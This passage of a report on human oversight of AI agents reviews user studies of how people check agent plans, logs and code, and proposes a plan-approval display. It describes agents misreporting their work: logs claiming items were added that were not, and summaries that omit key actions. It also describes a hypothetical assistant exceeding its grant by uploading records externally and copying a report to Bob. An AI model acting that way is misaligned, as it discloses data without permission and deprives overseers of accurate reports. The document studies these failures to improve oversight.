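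Rejecting a plan can also be an ordinary part of drafting it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Some of the developers went through several versions of a plan with the agent, asking questions such as why the code needed two classes. They wanted to settle the design early so they would have less to review later. A developer who works this way may reject many first drafts without considering what the agent is entitled to do.

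### Editing a plan before the agent starts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people improves plans and helps them judge when to trust one. In the study, 248 people used an assistant for six simulated tasks. Some could edit the assistant's plans, some could correct each of its actions as it worked, some could do both, and some neither.

The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted it to produce the correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted one with a lower grade. The table gives the average grades and the range of calibrated trust across the four groups.

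| Task | Grade without editing | Grade with editing | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 11% to 27% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11% to 21% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 3% to 10% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 80% to 97% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 82% to 90% |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 75% to 85% |

Calibrated trust averaged 50% or 51% across the six tasks in every group. Three of the original plans were good and three were flawed, so someone who trusted all six without reading them would also have scored 50%. Most participants trusted the flawed plans, and being able to edit them made no difference overall.

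Editing helped with the currency plan, which put two transactions into one step although the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Nobody got the right outcome without editing, while 10–13% of those who could edit the plan did. But editing made all three good plans worse. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from 89–95% to 75–82%.

Correcting the assistant while it worked helped most with the trip. The plan was good, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. The outcome was right for 22% to 23% of participants who could correct each action and 3% to 6% of those who could not.

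The currency plan was a rather unfair test of trust. It mentioned both transactions, so a reader could reasonably expect both to happen, but participants had to remember from a tutorial that the software would perform only one. People who approve real plans face a similar problem, because the software turns the sentence they read into a tool call they may never see. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan.

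The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long outdated. A current model would make fewer of these mistakes, but its flawed plans might be more convincing. The flaws affected how well the plans would do what the user asked, so the study did not test whether people notice when a plan exceeds the agent's authority.

### Finding errors in a finished record

People might judge a record of completed work better than a plan, because the record contains the results as well as the intentions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues examined this in three studies of 12 people each (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

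In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. In another task, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to a food order, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

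The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. One was a flowchart of the steps, and another was a written summary with links to screenshots. The third listed the task's requirements, marked as met or unmet, and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Display | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when it was right | Average time |
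|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests why the flowchart did badly. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and compared prices without showing that it read the wrong price.

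For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. They were right in 37 of 48 cases (77%) with the new interface and 35 of 48 (73%) with the ordinary record. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record.

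The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so accuracy rose slightly only because they stopped rejecting right answers. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

The green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so the interface showed a tick whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if the record was wrong. Participants could also use the web to redo the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the interfaces. With only 12 people, the study can't rule out a modest improvement, but it gives reason not to assume that a clearer display is more accurate.

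### Active checking that misses the defect

People can also check an agent's work without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the tests provided. The instructions explained that these tests covered only basic functions.

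In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The table covers the 71 hidden-defect cases with a recorded outcome.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
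| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39%. By Dissanayake and colleagues' own count, participants produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect in 35 of the 71 cases, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that they never did. The most common failure came before that stage, in 23 cases where participants went no further than general checks such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants saw the result that revealed the defect but misread it.

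Confidence was a poor guide to success. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent more of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A system that measures attention by clicks and keystrokes could therefore mistake attentive reviewers for inattentive ones.

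After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because participants targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. The feedback probably helped, although practice may have too. Principals seldom get such feedback on whether an agent stayed within its authority, since Alice can receive a good report even after an unauthorised upload.

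A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from six people, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Checking for overreach requires the same kind of targeted evidence. To find out whether the upload was allowed, the principal has to compare its destination with what the grant permits. Rereading the finished report would take effort without showing whether the upload was allowed.

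### How developers review agents' work

Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers about their ordinary work. They described four shortcuts for reviewing what an agent had done:

- They treated the plan as an accurate account of the agent's work.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar to them.

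These shortcuts save a great deal of time, and some are reasonable. Good tests, for example, can be better evidence than a hurried reading of the code. But in the experiments described earlier, agents often departed from the plans they had declared, and a developer who takes the first shortcut and reviews the plan instead of the work will miss those departures. The last shortcut removes the check where the developer is least likely to notice a mistake.

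Few of the developers watched their agents work, and most never deliberately read the agents' reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers assigned small tasks that finished quickly. Practices varied, and one developer working on an established system read and approved every line. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so habits may have changed as agents have taken on longer tasks.

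Where it applies, the EU's AI Act will require more than skimming. Under its human oversight rule, described on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk systems must let their overseers understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output and stop the system. The EU postponed the rule in 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives sorting job applications and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, so an assistant that only prepares expense reports would probably fall outside the rule. Even where the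 rule applies, awareness of over-reliance may not be enough, since the programmers in the hidden-defect study knew that the tests were limited and were still confident in faulty code.

### Too little detail or too much

Bansal and colleagues list choosing the right level of detail among the general problems of communication between people and agents. Suppose the assistant has finished Alice's report and writes this summary:

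> I summarised the approved records, had the draft reviewed and emailed the report to Alice.

Every statement is true, and the principal can read it in a few seconds. The full trace has 120 tool calls, including these:

```
 61  read_file("approved/march.csv")
 62  merge_files("approved", output="all_records.csv")
 63  upload("all_records.csv", service="QuickSum", keep_days=30)
 64  get_summary(job=1182)
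...
117  send_mail(to="Alice", cc="Bob", attach="report.pdf")
```

The two lines that matter most to the principal are line 63, where the assistant sends the records to an outside service that will keep them for 30 days, and line 117, where it copies the report to Bob. The summary leaves out the arguments (the values the assistant passes to each tool), which contain the important information. The trace includes them, but reading it at 15 seconds a call would take half an hour, and the principal might have been able to write the report in that time.

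A medium-length account wouldn't necessarily solve this. If the assistant shortened every step equally, line 117 might become "emailed the report", which still omits Bob. The display has to keep details that affect authority, such as recipients, destinations, amounts and what happens to data afterwards, even if it drops other steps entirely. If the assistant chooses the details, it can leave out important ones, by mistake or deliberately. A separate program could instead use fixed rules to select the details from the prepared tool calls.

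### A plan display for Alice's report

The display below is a design inferred from these studies and the checking systems described earlier. It appears after the assistant has read the records and prepared its next calls, but before anything leaves the company. In this example, the grant allows the assistant to show the draft to the company's reviewing agent but not to upload the records.

**Decision needed: step 1 is outside the grant**

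| Next step | Established by the system | The assistant's account, unchecked | Limits and consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the records to QuickSum | An outside company would receive 40 records with dates, amounts and suppliers, and keep them for 30 days. The file exceeds the local tool's limit. | Splitting the file would make the summary less accurate. | Outside the grant. Nobody can reliably undo the disclosure. |
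| 2. Show the draft to the reviewing agent | The agent belongs to the company and would receive only the draft. | The review should catch wrong totals. | Within the grant. |
| 3. Email the report to Alice | The address matches the company directory. There are no other recipients. | Alice needs the report this week. | Within the grant until 6 p.m. on Friday, if the draft passes review. Nobody can undo it. |

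*Not known:* whether QuickSum passes records to other companies.

*Alternative:* split the file and summarise the parts locally. This needs no further permission. The assistant estimates that it would take 40 minutes longer.

*If you refuse, or a step changes:* the system blocks the upload or the changed step, and the assistant asks again.

The principal can see at once that there is one real decision to make and that the upload can be avoided. The display omits the steps that read and merge the approved records, since these stay inside the company and within the grant. It puts the file size and the assistant's claim about accuracy in different columns, because the system can measure the size but can't check the claim. If they appeared together, the correct file size could make the unchecked claim more convincing.

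The system's own records can be wrong too, so the display should let the principal open the record behind each entry in the second column and see when the system last checked it.

Researchers have tested only some of these features on people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested lists of requirements and assumptions, links to evidence, and separate marks for requirements the agent had failed to meet and those it could not confirm. Their final interface combined them all, so we can't tell from the study which ones helped people find errors faster or raised their confidence in wrong answers.

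The evidence for separating established facts from the agent's account, and for reporting an action's effects, comes from tests of automated checkers (Caper, and Zhu and Wang's server). It is unclear whether people would benefit as much. Magentic-UI asks for approval before irreversible actions, but the three studies did not isolate the effect of marking such steps or test marks for the limits of a grant.

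The false confidence in the third study is the best reason for caution. The display therefore has no green ticks or overall verdict, but the words "within the grant" might reassure people just as much. Researchers could test this by giving people a mix of sound plans and plans with planted overreach, such as a copy to Bob or the use of an expired grant. They would have to record the reason for each refusal as well as the number of refusals, because a principal might reject a plan only because the report needs a chart, without noticing the copy to Bob.
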